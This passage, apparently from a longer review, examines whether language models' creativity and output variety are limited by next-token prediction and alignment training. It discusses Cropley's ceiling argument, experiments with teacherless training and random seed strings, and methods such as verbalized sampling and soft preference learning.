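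A group can lose out even when every member has a good idea, if they all have the same one. Suppose each idea has a 10 percent chance of being a great success. Ten people with ten unrelated ideas have a 65 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If all ten have the same idea, the chance is 10 percent. Even if a model gave all ten the same idea and it had a 20 percent chance, the ten unrelated ideas would still be more than three times as likely to produce a success. Variety similarly improved the social scientists' combined predictions about academic papers.

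In Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*, Wenger advises people who want a distinctive product to brainstorm with a diverse group instead of relying on AI. This is sound advice for a company that can organize such a group. Someone working alone has less reason to follow it, because the model may well improve their own idea, while the loss of variety mostly harms others. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this a social dilemma.

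## Theory and small-model experiments on next-token prediction

Groups of people produce more varied ideas than groups of language models. One suspected cause is that a model writes one token at a time and favors tokens that its training data makes likely. Some researchers argue that this limits how original the text can be. One argument rests on a short calculation, and another on experiments in which researchers trained small models in different ways and counted how many new, correct answers each one produced.

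### Cropley's ceiling

David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation at the University of South Australia, published the calculation in the *Journal of Creative Behavior* in November 2025. In the preprint, *The Cat Sat on the xxx?*, he claims that the creativity of a language model's output has a fundamental upper limit at the boundary between amateur and professional work.

Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, explains the argument with the sentence in the title. After "The cat sat on the", the word "mat" is very probable. It fits, so Cropley counts it as effective, but everyone expects it, so it has almost no novelty. "Red wrench" is unexpected, but it makes little sense. Cropley concludes that in a language model novelty falls as effectiveness rises, and he sets novelty at 1 − E, where E is effectiveness. Like Simonton, he multiplies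 the two:

C = E × (1 − E)

| Kind of word | Effectiveness (E) | Novelty (1 − E) | Creativity (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| In between | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Surprising | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The right-hand side equals 0.25 − (E − 0.5)². A square is never negative, so C is at most 0.25, and it reaches that value only when E is 0.5.

Cropley compared 0.25 with human performance data and placed it between little-c and Pro-c in the Four-C model. He also cites studies in which AI stories and solutions ranked between the 40th and 50th percentiles of human work. According to Cropley, a skilled writer can occasionally produce something both original and effective, but an LLM "never will." In a University of South Australia press release (2025), he says that expert-level creativity would need a new architecture that can generate ideas "not tied to past statistical patterns."

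The algebra is correct, so the ceiling stands or falls with the assumptions behind it.

### Probability is not effectiveness

A word's probability depends on how many other words would also fit, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose ten words, including "mat," "sofa" and "windowsill," could complete "The cat sat on the" equally well, and a model gives each a probability of 0.1. Under the formula, each word would be only 10 percent effective, although all ten fit perfectly. Probability is an especially poor measure of effectiveness in open-ended writing, the kind of work the argument is about, because nearly every step has many good options.

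The maximum of 0.25 also depends on the assumption that novelty is exactly 1 − E. Novelty could fall as effectiveness rises without following a straight line. If it were 1 − E², for example, it would still run from 1 down to 0, but the highest possible score would be about 0.385, at E = 0.58. The figure of 0.25 matters only because Cropley compares it with a scale of human creativity, and a different curve would give a different position on that scale. He acknowledges that the straight line simplifies more complex ideas from information theory, where the surprise of a word is usually −log₂ of its probability. On that measure, a word with a probability of 0.5 has 1 bit of surprise and a word with a probability of 0.01 has 6.6 bits, and there is no upper limit.

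The equation would also apply to human writers. A program trained on all of a novelist's books could estimate the probability of each word in the next book, and putting those probabilities into E × (1 − E) would cap the novelist's score at 0.25 too. Cropley exempts people by assuming that they can combine extreme novelty with extreme effectiveness, which is what the argument needed to show.

Some evidence supports a weaker version of the trade-off. In Saakyan and colleagues' study, the OLMo models' rarer phrases fitted their context less well, unlike those of the *New Yorker* writers. But researchers can measure this tendency and perhaps reduce it, and it is not a necessary result of using probabilities.

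### Whole answers and repeated attempts

Readers judge a story or an idea as a whole, but Cropley's formula scores a single word. If every word in a 100-word answer has a probability of 0.9, the probability of that exact answer is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. A model may therefore almost never give a particular answer even though every word in it is expected. Applying the formula to the whole answer would make its effectiveness about 0.00003, which is absurd when every word is sensible.

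Franceschelli and Musolesi also argue, in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, that an agent's product can be creative even if each step toward it was standard, especially when the creativity lies in combining familiar things. They add that a creative step may not make the product creative, as when a chef invents a new way to cut carrots that makes no difference to the stew.

Cropley also assumes that the model writes one answer, taking the most likely word each time or drawing at random. He lists this as a limitation, along with leaving out careful prompting and human editing. Many systems now make a large number of attempts and keep the good ones. *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (2026) describes a research loop in which a model proposes an idea and writes the code for it, a program tests the change, and the change is kept only if it beats the current version.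 In Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?*, James Lei, who runs a platform for class-action lawsuits, calls creativity "generation plus selection against a purpose." His description fits these systems well, though most of the people quoted in the article run businesses and have not studied the question.

Selecting from many attempts can make a rare success likely. If one answer in a hundred is excellent and a reliable test can recognize it, a single attempt succeeds 1 percent of the time and 300 attempts succeed about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Systems of this kind produced the computer-checked proofs of 2026. A proof checker can only reject bad ideas and contributes none of its own, which counters the objection a defender of the ceiling could raise, that the test supplies the creativity. Selection helps much less with stories, where no reliable test exists.

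*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) compares systems that use language models to search for better solutions to optimization problems. The more elaborate systems generally found more varied solutions than a simple system did, but the highest-scoring runs eventually produced near-copies of the same answer.

*AI, Math, and the Myth of Infinite Creativity* (2025), a short blog post, concludes that Cropley showed only that, under specific assumptions, models cannot maximize both qualities. That seems right. We still learn very little from the number 0.25, because it comes from the straight line.

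Franceschelli and Musolesi propose a narrower limit. They accept that agents already produce new, valuable and surprising work by combining and exploring ideas. Their example is GPT-5.2, which noticed a pattern in a set of expressions in theoretical physics and proposed a general formula. But they argue that a probability model of human language cannot transform a field by dropping one of the field's defining rules. They also argue that letting an agent write its own tools does not remove this limit, because the same model writes the tools.

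This is hard to test, as they admit, and it also makes a similar jump from how a model works to what it can never do. The rule for turning scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so a model can in principle write any text unless the software discards unlikely tokens. The important limit is how rarely it writes good, unusual text, which depends on its training.

### A leap of thought

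In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) at Google Research and Carnegie Mellon University directly measured the effect of training. They wanted to study originality without relying on anyone's taste, and it is hard to show that an answer is original when a model was trained on most of the internet. They therefore designed small tasks in which a program could check every output against the complete training data.

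They were interested in work that needs what they call a leap of thought, as in the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The answer comes last, but the writer has to think of it before choosing "shoes" and "spies", which have nothing else in common. A leap of thought involves making several connected choices in advance, at least partly at random, without spelling them out in the text. A sentence like "the cat chased a rat" needs no leap, because the writer can choose each word along the way.

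Two of the tasks represent combinational creativity. In one, sibling discovery, the training data comes from a hidden network of five "parents" with 500 "children" each. An example lists two children and then the parent they share, in the same order as spies, shoes and sneakers. The model has to produce new triples.

In the triangle discovery task, a model must name three points that are all linked to one another in a network of 999 points. Nagarajan and colleagues compare this to writing a certain kind of cryptic crossword clue. In "Some assassin in Japan", the whole clue defines "ninja", and "some" also indicates that the answer is hidden within the phrase, in "assassi*n in Ja*pan". The setter has to find a word, a definition and a hiding place that all fit each other.

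The other two tasks represent exploratory creativity. In circle construction, the model writes a scrambled list of links that can be rearranged into a closed loop. The list (3,7), (1,3), (7,1) is correct because it can be reordered to go from 1 to 3 to 7 and back to 1. The lists in the experiments have nine points, taken from a set of 15. Line construction is the same except that the path ends without returning to its start. Two lists with the same scrambling pattern but different numbers count as duplicates, much as two stories with the same plot but different character names would.

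### Counting the creative answers

The score, which Nagarajan and colleagues call algorithmic creativity, is the share of outputs that are correct, new and not repeated:

score = (different outputs that are coherent and not in the training data) / (all outputs)

Their worked example for sibling discovery has eight outputs. Three are incoherent, for instance because the children do not share the named parent, two are copied from training examples, and one repeats an earlier output. The remaining two give a score of 2/8, or 0.25, which matches Cropley's figure only by coincidence. In their triangle example, three of ten outputs are incoherent, four are copied from training and two are repeats, so the score is 1/10. Naming the corners of a known triangle in a different order does not add to the score.

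The score combines requirements that most other tests measure separately. A model scores 1/1,000 if it gives the same excellent new answer a thousand times, or if it gives one new answer and recites 999 different training examples.

### Why next-token learning is short-sighted

Nagarajan and colleagues call next-token learning "myopic", and the sibling discovery task illustrates why. The sensible way to write a triple is to choose a parent without writing it down, write two of its children, and then write the parent. A model that did this would need to learn only the 5 × 500 = 2,500 links between parents and children.

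In ordinary training, however, the model receives the true earlier tokens as input when it predicts each token. When it learns to predict the parent, it already has both children, so it only has to look up the parent they share. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Once the model has learned this shortcut, predicting the last token does not train it to plan the parent in advance.

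The second child is then the difficult token. Without a plan, the model has to learn which children can follow which, and there are about 1.25 million ordered pairs of siblings. Nagarajan and colleagues trained the larger of their two main models on 50,000 triples, in which each of the 2,500 links appears about 40 times but only about 4 percent of the pairs appear at all. The theory therefore predicts that next-token training will learn the task, but slowly and with too much memorizing. They describe this as inefficient use of data, not as an impossibility.

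They tested the explanation by moving the parent to the front of each triple, so that a model no longer had to plan it without writing it out first. Next-token training did better, as they had predicted, but it still scored far below the alternative method described next, even when that method was trained on the original order. The alternative method did best of all on the reversed order. The hidden parent seems to be only part of the problem. The other three tasks don't have an easier order, because every token depends on all the others.

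### Training on several tokens at once

Teacherless training removes the shortcut by replacing the earlier tokens of each answer with meaningless placeholders, so the model has to learn to predict the whole answer from the prompt alone. Nagarajan and colleagues mixed this with ordinary next-token training, because teacherless training is hard to do by itself. They also tried a diffusion model, which starts with every token hidden, then fills in and refines the whole answer over 128 steps.

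The researchers fine-tuned Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on each task and scored 1,024 outputs per test, averaging over four training runs. Teacherless training raised the score significantly on all four tasks, and by nearly five times on the two discovery tasks. They had chosen a learning rate that suited next-token training, so the comparison did not favor teacherless training.

The diffusion model had 90 million parameters, so the fair comparison was a similarly small version of GPT-2. Diffusion scored up to five times as high as next-token training. Teacherless training helped these small models much less or not at all. Models with about 400 million parameters gave similar results.

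In nearly all settings, models scored low mainly because they copied from the training data, and next-token models copied far more than the others. In one run on sibling discovery, the next-token model's outputs stayed more varied than the teacherless model's throughout training, but its score peaked after about 10,000 steps and then fell as it repeated more training examples. The teacherless model overtook it after 20,000 steps, so a test of variety alone would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

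Nagarajan and colleagues showed that teacherless training does not make a model too weak to memorize. When they prompted the model with the same random letters it had received with each training example, it reproduced the training data perfectly. It did not rely on these memorized examples when the letters were new.

Cropley argues that the limit comes from the mechanism that produces a model's output. The teacherless and next-token models had the same architecture, and both wrote their answers one token at a time from the same kind of probabilities, but on two tasks one scored nearly five times as high as the other. The mechanism therefore does not determine how creative a model is, at least on these tasks.

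### Random letters at the start

The other experiment changed where a model's randomness comes from. Normally, a program adds it at the end, by drawing each token at random from the model's probabilities. Nagarajan and colleagues instead put ten random capital letters in front of each training example, a method they call seed-conditioning. Given new random letters at test time, the model could write varied answers even when it always took the most likely token.

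The random letters made a large difference for Gemma, which scored almost zero without them when tokens were drawn at random. Much of that output was coherent, but the model was apparently writing a single original answer over and over. Longer strings of letters worked better. The letters made the answers more varied but did not reduce copying from training data, so their effect is separate from that of teacherless training. They did not help the diffusion model.

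Nagarajan and colleagues say they don't know why this works, since the letters carry no information about the answer. They suggest that a random choice at the start may let the model develop one idea, whereas a random choice at the end requires probabilities that cover many ideas at once. For the joke, it is easier to settle on "sneakers" and write toward it than to choose "shoes" while keeping every possible punchline open.

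Part of the random letters' benefit came from offsetting a limit on sampling. With the small GPT-2 model, the software sampled only from the 50 most likely tokens, a standard setting. Sibling and triangle discovery have more than 50 possible tokens, so this limit excluded many good answers, which the random letters made possible again. On these two tasks, the random letters had no advantage over ordinary sampling once the limit was removed. The limit cannot explain the results with Gemma, which ran without it.

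Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Token Divergence*, later used the same four tasks to test a new way of sampling tokens. They ran a much shallower module alongside the full model to make a quick guess at the next token, then shifted the full model's probabilities toward or away from that guess. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the full model gives one of them a 40 percent probability while the shallow module gives it 10 percent. A shift of 0.5 toward the shallow guess lowers that token's probability to about 23 percent, and a shift of 0.5 away raises it to about 58 percent.

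Changing the temperature alone cannot reorder the tokens in this way. On all four tasks, the best combination of temperature and shift scored significantly higher than the best temperature alone. Shifting toward the quick guess helped on the discovery tasks, mainly because the models copied less. The construction tasks improved with a shift away from it, which can make the structures correct more often.

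Herrmann and colleagues also tried the method on short stories by an existing model with 7 billion parameters. A slight shift away from the quick guess gave the best overall impression, and a larger shift gave the fewest unsurprising stories. A language model judged the stories, so this is only weak evidence of what readers would think.

### From small tasks to real writing

The tasks are deliberately tiny, and Nagarajan and colleagues list many limits. All the novelty is in-distribution, meaning that new answers are of exactly the same kind as the training examples. A new triple of siblings is like a new joke in a familiar format, and nothing in the tasks corresponds to inventing a new format. The tasks don't test Boden's transformational creativity, and they don't involve taste, culture or anything a reader might care about. On some tasks, every method's answers were still far from varied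 enough, so a result five times as high is not necessarily good.

Nagarajan and colleagues also tried a more realistic task, summarizing news articles from two collections. With the larger GPT-2 models, teacherless training gave slightly more varied summaries of the same quality on one collection, but not consistently on the other. Smaller models showed no such gain, and random letters had no effect on variety. They point out that summaries leave little room for invention, so this experiment neither confirms nor refutes the main result.

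Nagarajan and colleagues argue that failing a minimal task is more informative than passing it, since a method that fails there will also fail on harder ones. This argument is less convincing for large models, because they expect the weakness they found, a need for more data, to shrink as the data grows. In their sibling discovery test, the small next-token model still fell short of the best possible score as the data increased, while the teacherless model nearly reached it. But a commercial model trains on trillions of words in which spies, sneaking and sneakers appear together in many different orders. Nobody has trained two models of that size, one with each method, and compared their jokes.

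Aditi Raghunathan, a co-author of the study, repeats its conclusions in *Visual General Intelligence* (2026) and argues that models that generate images and video need the same kind of test. Her proposal adds no evidence about language.

### Models that write a plan first

Everything above concerns models that answer without writing out any working first. A reasoning model can write "punchline: sneakers; spies sneak" in its working and then compose the joke, so it works in the easy order instead of the hard one. It could also write a loop in order, as 1, 3, 7 and back to 1, and then copy out the links in scrambled order. Neither method needs a hidden plan, so written working should make a coherent answer much easier to produce. The reasoning models' better results on new riddles are consistent with this.

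Nagarajan and colleagues did not test reasoning models, but they give reasons to doubt that written reasoning would overcome these limits. Methods such as written reasoning aim to improve a single answer, and it is unclear how to make them favor answers that differ from one another and from the training data. Writing out ideas may also be a slow way to search. A new analogy can connect any two things a person knows, but a model searching this way can compare only the candidates it has written down, so a full search would require it to write out nearly everything it had read.

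The last objection is weaker than it was in 2025, because companies can now afford enormous searches. Claude, for example, went through 650 failed ideas before reaching its partial result on the zeta function. Such a search doesn't have to cover everything if the model's first guesses are good. The objection about variety has held up better, since models that reasoned before writing reused character names no less often. A plan helps a model reach the punchline it has chosen, but the model still chooses that punchline by next-token prediction and may choose the same one every time. Franceschelli and Musolesi are more hopeful. They observe that original prompts tend to produce original answers, and suggest that several differing lines of reasoning might have the same effect as a more original prompt.

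Some researchers now combine reasoning with random letters. One prompt in *String Seed of Thought* (2025) supplies a different random string with each request and tells the model to think carefully and use the string to guide any random choice. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) includes similar prompts in its comparisons, which cover models such as Claude Opus 4.8 with reasoning switched on. Unlike seed-conditioning, these prompts need no special training, because the model can work out in writing how to use the letters. It could, for example, list ten punchlines, add up the letters' positions in the alphabet and use the last digit of the total to pick one. The random string adds little, however, if the model lists the same ten punchlines every time.

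## Experiments on alignment training, prompting and sampling

Alignment training comes after a model has learned to predict the next token, and it has up to three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference learning, it learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning with automatic checks, it receives a reward when a program confirms that its answer is right. Researchers can test a model before and after each stage to find out how much of the sameness in its answers comes from alignment training.

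### Why preference learning exaggerates majorities

Preference learning usually relies on a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score r. The difference between two scores predicts how many raters will prefer one answer to the other:

share preferring A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If 60 percent of raters prefer answer A and 40 percent prefer answer B, the difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. Developers then adjust the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving far from its original probabilities. The setting β controls the strength of the penalty. The model that strikes the best balance gives each answer y a weight

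weight(y) ∝ P₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where P₀(y) is the answer's probability before preference learning. According to Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1.

Suppose the original model was equally likely to give A or B. With β at 0.1, the formula multiplies the reward difference by ten, and exp(4.05) is about 58. The trained model therefore gives A about 58 times as often as B, or about 98 percent of the time, though four raters in ten preferred B. The table shows how often the model would give the favorite at other settings.

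| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |

Real training only approaches this optimum, so the figures indicate the direction of the pressure, not the exact behavior of any product. Exaggerating the majority preference helps when disagreement comes from random error, because it removes noise as a vote would. Raters disagreed on 37 percent of the pairs in one data set that Slocum and colleagues used, and researchers attribute much of that to random error. Exaggeration does harm when the minority has a legitimate taste or a better method.

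### Typicality bias

Raters may also share a preference for the familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and argue that it would narrow a model's output even if the reward model captured people's preferences perfectly. They cite psychological research in which people liked things they had encountered before and rated easy-to-read text as truer and better. The general readers who preferred smooth prose in the fiction contests may have had the same bias.

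Zhang and colleagues split the reward into the true quality of an answer and a bonus for familiarity, with τ for the strength of the bias:

r(y) = quality(y) + τ × log P₀(y)

P₀ works as a measure of familiarity because the original model learned it from an enormous amount of ordinary text. Putting this reward into the earlier formula gives

weight(y) ∝ P₀(y)^(1 + τ/β) × exp(quality(y)/β)

When two jokes are equally good, the quality terms cancel and only the power changes the ratio between them. With invented values of 0.2 for τ and 0.1 for β, the power is 3. If the original model gave the two jokes in a ratio of 60 to 40, the trained model gives them in a ratio of about 77 to 23. Such ties are common in creative work, where many answers are good enough, so a slight bias can determine which one a model gives.

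To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. Raters gave higher helpfulness scores to the answers to which a base model, one with only the first phase of training, assigned higher probability. The estimated strength of the bias was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. These numbers depend on the rating scale and on an average over tokens, so they cannot be used directly in the formula. Equally correct answers may also differ in other ways, such as clarity, and if the more probable answers were clearer, part of the apparent bias was good judgement.

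### How much variety alignment removes

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) compared five pairs of small open models, each with one aligned and one unaligned model. The models played many different people and answered questions such as which color goes with "chalk" or whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. The aligned models generally gave less varied answers, but no model of either kind matched the variety of real people. Alignment therefore did not explain the whole gap, though most of the unaligned models had already gone through supervised fine-tuning.

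*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) uses a branching factor to measure how severe the narrowing is. This is the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave as much uncertainty as the model's actual probabilities do. It is about 3.4 for the four words that could follow "So long and thanks for" in Jurafsky and Martin's example, and about 1.2 for a model that gives one word a 95 percent probability and another 5 percent.

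Alignment cut the branching factor of Llama models two- to fivefold overall, and by as much as tenfold at the start of an answer, from 12 to 1.2. This helps explain why changing the temperature often does little for an aligned model, since few plausible words are left to choose from. The branching factor of base models also fell when Yang and colleagues gave them a short opening in the style of an aligned model. They suspect that alignment mostly steers a model onto narrow paths that it had already learned in the first phase of training.

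In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested which training stage reduces the variety of a model's answers. They used Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers publish a copy of the model after every stage. For each prompt in 15 tasks, they collected 16 answers and measured the average embedding distance between them. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

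| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference learning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, with reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Both fully aligned versions lost about two-thirds of their variety, but preference learning was not the main cause in either. The Think version lost most of its variety earlier, while it was imitating answers by only two other models. Karouzos and colleagues therefore blame narrow training data as well as the training method. Their evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the two versions differ in more than the source of their examples, and the Instruct version began as a copy of the Think version as it stood after its first stage.

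Some of the lost variety came from mistakes. On grade-school mathematics problems, the base model was right 56 percent of the time on one attempt and the Think version 93 percent. A model that stops making errors will give more uniform answers, and that loss of variety is not a problem. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct answers only. The share of the loss that remained was 57 to 64 percent in mathematics, less than 10 percent on one coding test, and 83 percent on a test of following precise instructions.

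Alignment can't make stories less varied by removing wrong answers, because stories have none. The base model's 16 stories per prompt had as much variety as about 6.9 entirely different stories, and the aligned models' had as much as about 2.6. Yet a model judge preferred the aligned models' stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. RL-Zero's stories were nearly as varied as the base model's, but no better. Alignment made individual stories better but more alike, much as help from a model did for human writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment. The aligned models also used a wider vocabulary while expressing more similar meanings, which agrees with Qiu and colleagues' finding of similar content in different words.

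These results come from models with 7 billion parameters. They are strong evidence that later training removes variety, regardless of the exact size of the "hivemind" effect among commercial models. They include no human answers, so they don't show how varied people would be on the same prompts.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use cannot restore variety by themselves. However, they tested only one such change, switching off the Think version's written reasoning, which lowered accuracy and restored almost no variety. Zhang and colleagues tried another, which they call verbalized sampling, where the user asks for several answers together with their probabilities, as in "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities."

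In their example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee told the same one every time, about a coffee that got mugged. Asked for five jokes with probabilities, it gave five different ones, including "Cold brew is just coffee that took a gap year to find itself." They attribute this to alignment, which they say pushes a model toward the most typical response to a request. The most typical single joke is always the same, but a typical set of jokes is varied. The model writes the probabilities as part of its text, and the software doesn't calculate them.

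Zhang and colleagues tested models from 2025 on continuing poems and stories and on writing jokes. The comparison has to include an ordinary request for five answers, because a model can avoid repeating a joke it has just written.

| Task and measure | One answer at a time | Five at once | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, embedding score (0–100) | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, embedding score (0–100) | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
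| Jokes, embedding score (0–100) | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating (1–4) | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating (1–4) | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating (1–4) | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Verbalized sampling made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as single requests did. For jokes, nearly 90 percent of the gain in the embedding score came from asking for five jokes at once. Asking for probabilities mattered more for stories, where human raters saw almost no benefit from a list without them.

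An independent check of verbalized sampling was less favorable. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) left the method out of its main experiments because it did about as well as a plain request for all possible answers, or worse. On simple questions with up to 50 answers, GPT-4o reached 89.8 percent coverage with the plain request and 84.3 percent when it also gave probabilities. Llama 8B did slightly better with probabilities, at 89.8 percent against 88.6. These questions call for lists of facts rather than stories, so the two sets of results may not conflict. Asking for several answers at once is an easy and reliable improvement, but the value of adding probabilities depends on the task.

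The basic version of verbalized sampling also lowered quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judge, scored it about 4 points below single requests for smaller models and about 3 points below for larger ones. Variants that told the model to think first, or that continued over several turns, avoided most of that loss, and larger models even improved. *Verbalized Sampling* also describes controlling variety by asking only for answers with a probability below some threshold. Lower thresholds gave more varied answers.

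### Changing the goal of preference learning

Soft preference learning, the remedy proposed by Slocum and colleagues, works on the cause they identified. The usual penalty does two jobs at once. It keeps the model close to answers that it originally found likely, and it rewards the model for spreading its probability over many answers. Soft preference learning gives the second job its own setting, α, so the weight becomes

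weight(y) ∝ P₀(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α)

When the two answers start out equally likely, α replaces β in the table of majorities. If 60 percent of raters prefer one answer, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the share of the model's responses that give that answer from 98 to 88 percent. Setting α to 1 lowers the share to 60 percent, exactly matching the raters.

Slocum and colleagues compared soft preference learning with ordinary preference learning on a 7-billion-parameter model. Asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor, the ordinary model kept using the name Amelia. Raising its temperature to 1.4 produced other names but also fragments of computer code. Soft preference learning produced readable stories with different doctors and relatives. It works better than raising the temperature because it changes the probability of whole answers, whereas temperature alters one token at a time, and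 a single odd token can make the rest of the text incoherent.

They also tested whether variety helps a model solve problems. For example, a geometry problem might be solvable only with coordinates, even though 60 percent of the answers raters like use classical constructions. A model that uses coordinates in 40 percent of its attempts will almost certainly try them within ten attempts, but one that has learned to use classical constructions 98 percent of the time has only about a 16 percent chance of trying coordinates. On hard grade-school problems, with 128 attempts each, soft preference learning solved 10 percent more than ordinary preference learning, and it needed only 84 attempts to match what ordinary preference learning achieved with 128. *PRISM* (2026) cites several later studies in which repeated solution patterns limited the benefit of extra attempts.

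On easy and medium problems, however, ordinary preference learning did best, because it concentrates on the method most likely to work. The more varied models did worse on a single attempt, and very high settings of α also lowered the quality of ordinary chat answers. Slocum and colleagues got the best results with settings between the usual one and the one that exactly matches the raters.

Other researchers change which answers training rewards. Song's survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one method that keeps rare, high-quality answers when choosing training examples, another that gives more weight to unique answers, and a third that rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

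### Steering a model's weights

*CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) altered six finished open models without further training. The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters (also called weights). The method runs a model on pairs of contrasting instructions, such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise", and scores each weight's importance from its size and the strength of the signals passing through it. It then selects the weights that are important for the creative instructions but not for the plain ones, and increases them by a fixed proportion.

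On the unrelated-words task, the altered models averaged the 94th percentile of people, compared with the 88th for models that only saw the creative instructions in their prompt. Schapiro, Park and colleagues chose the best settings for each model on this same test, which probably inflates the result. As a stricter test, they checked whether those settings carried over to other tasks by having 720 people rate alternative uses for objects and ideas for game-show challenges, without knowing which came from altered models.

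The raters found the altered models' uses more surprising and more original, with originality up by about a third of a standard deviation. Originality rose by a similar amount for the game-show challenges. But the raters found the uses less useful. One idea was to hollow out a book, glue in strips of wood and play it as a marimba. Raters scored it well above average for originality and surprise but below average for utility.

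The unaltered models' more original uses were also generally less useful. A method that only moves a model along this trade-off produces ideas that are newer but less valuable, and perhaps no more creative in the standard sense. Schapiro, Park and colleagues checked for a real gain by combining originality, surprise and utility in one measure. The altered models scored 15 percent higher on it, but the difference could be due to chance.

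Variety improved most on the single-word task. An unaltered model's ten most frequent words made up about a quarter of its output on this task, and the alteration cut that share by 10 percentage points. For uses and challenges, the similarity between answers fell by only about 2 to 6 percent. The alteration also lowered scores on a general knowledge exam by about 3 percentage points. Attempts to exclude the weights that mattered for the exam lowered the scores slightly more. This suggests that the same weights affect both variety and exam performance, though a better way of selecting weights might still separate the two effects.

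### Learning the spread of human answers

Most of this research treats too little variety as the only possible fault. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, published in September, found that models can also be too varied. Their measure resembles the one for repeated character names. It is the chance of a collision, meaning that two independent answers to the same prompt match:

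C = Σ p(a)²

C is the sum of the squared shares of each possible answer. If people split 50, 30 and 20 percent over three options in a survey, C is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.38. A model that splits 90, 5 and 5 percent has a C of about 0.82. Dividing the model's C by the human C gives a collision ratio of 2.1. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's, a higher ratio means mode collapse, and a lower ratio means too much variety.

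Skobelev and colleagues tested four small models on three large opinion surveys. Three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth started close to the human level. On programming problems, they compared the structure of programs instead of looking for exact matches. Two models varied less than human programmers and two varied more. Some of the extra variety may have come from errors, because the human programs had all passed their tests, while the models' programs only had to be readable as code.

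Ordinary fine-tuning on human answers moved the models toward the human level, whether they started above or below it. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every model's typical ratio was within 10 percent of 1 on every survey. Fine-tuning on fewer examples could move a model away from the human level. The model that began near that level rose to a ratio of 2.2 on one survey, with less than half its original variety, before recovering.

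The recovery has a mathematical explanation. The gap between a model's C and the human C is at most the square root of a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the human ones. If that measure is 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1. A model that learns how often people give each answer must therefore also learn how varied their answers are.

The result refutes the idea that language models inherently produce little variety. It also fits the fiction contest, in which GPT-4o overtook trained writers after fine-tuning on authors' books. But the method needs many human answers to imitate. Surveys and old programming problems have thousands, while a question that nobody has answered well has no distribution of good human answers to learn.

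### Variety and the right unusual answer

All of these remedies address the human lead in variety, and there is good evidence that training caused much of that lead. They help less with finding unusual answers that are also correct, which people have also often done better than models. A more varied model is more likely to produce such an answer, but something still has to identify it.

The Olmo base model, aligned models and RL-Zero each produced at least one right answer in 16 attempts on about 95 percent of the grade-school problems. The aligned models' advantage was that almost all of their individual attempts were right. Taking the most common of the 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think version's by 0.4, so a simple vote made up much of the base model's disadvantage.

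Voting among a model's answers works only when the right answer is also the most common one. On a test built around popular misconceptions, voting lowered the accuracy of every model because the misconception was the most common answer. Insight problems present the same difficulty, since most attempts will give the obvious but wrong answer. For a model prone to verification failure, as Grok 4 was on the Japanese riddles, asking for more answers would produce more candidates without making it easier to choose among them.

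Soft preference learning raised scores on hard mathematics, but the test counted a problem as solved if any of the 128 attempts was right. Finding the right attempt required an answer key, and a model has no such key for choosing among its attempts at a new riddle, a story or a product idea.

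## What the findings mean for trusting generated content

A limit on creativity is not in itself a reason to distrust what a language model writes, because a text can be accurate without being original. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, give the extreme example of a program that only ever prints "I am a language model", which is never false and never interesting. Much useful writing, such as a train timetable, needs accuracy more than originality, while fiction benefits from originality and does not need to be factually true.

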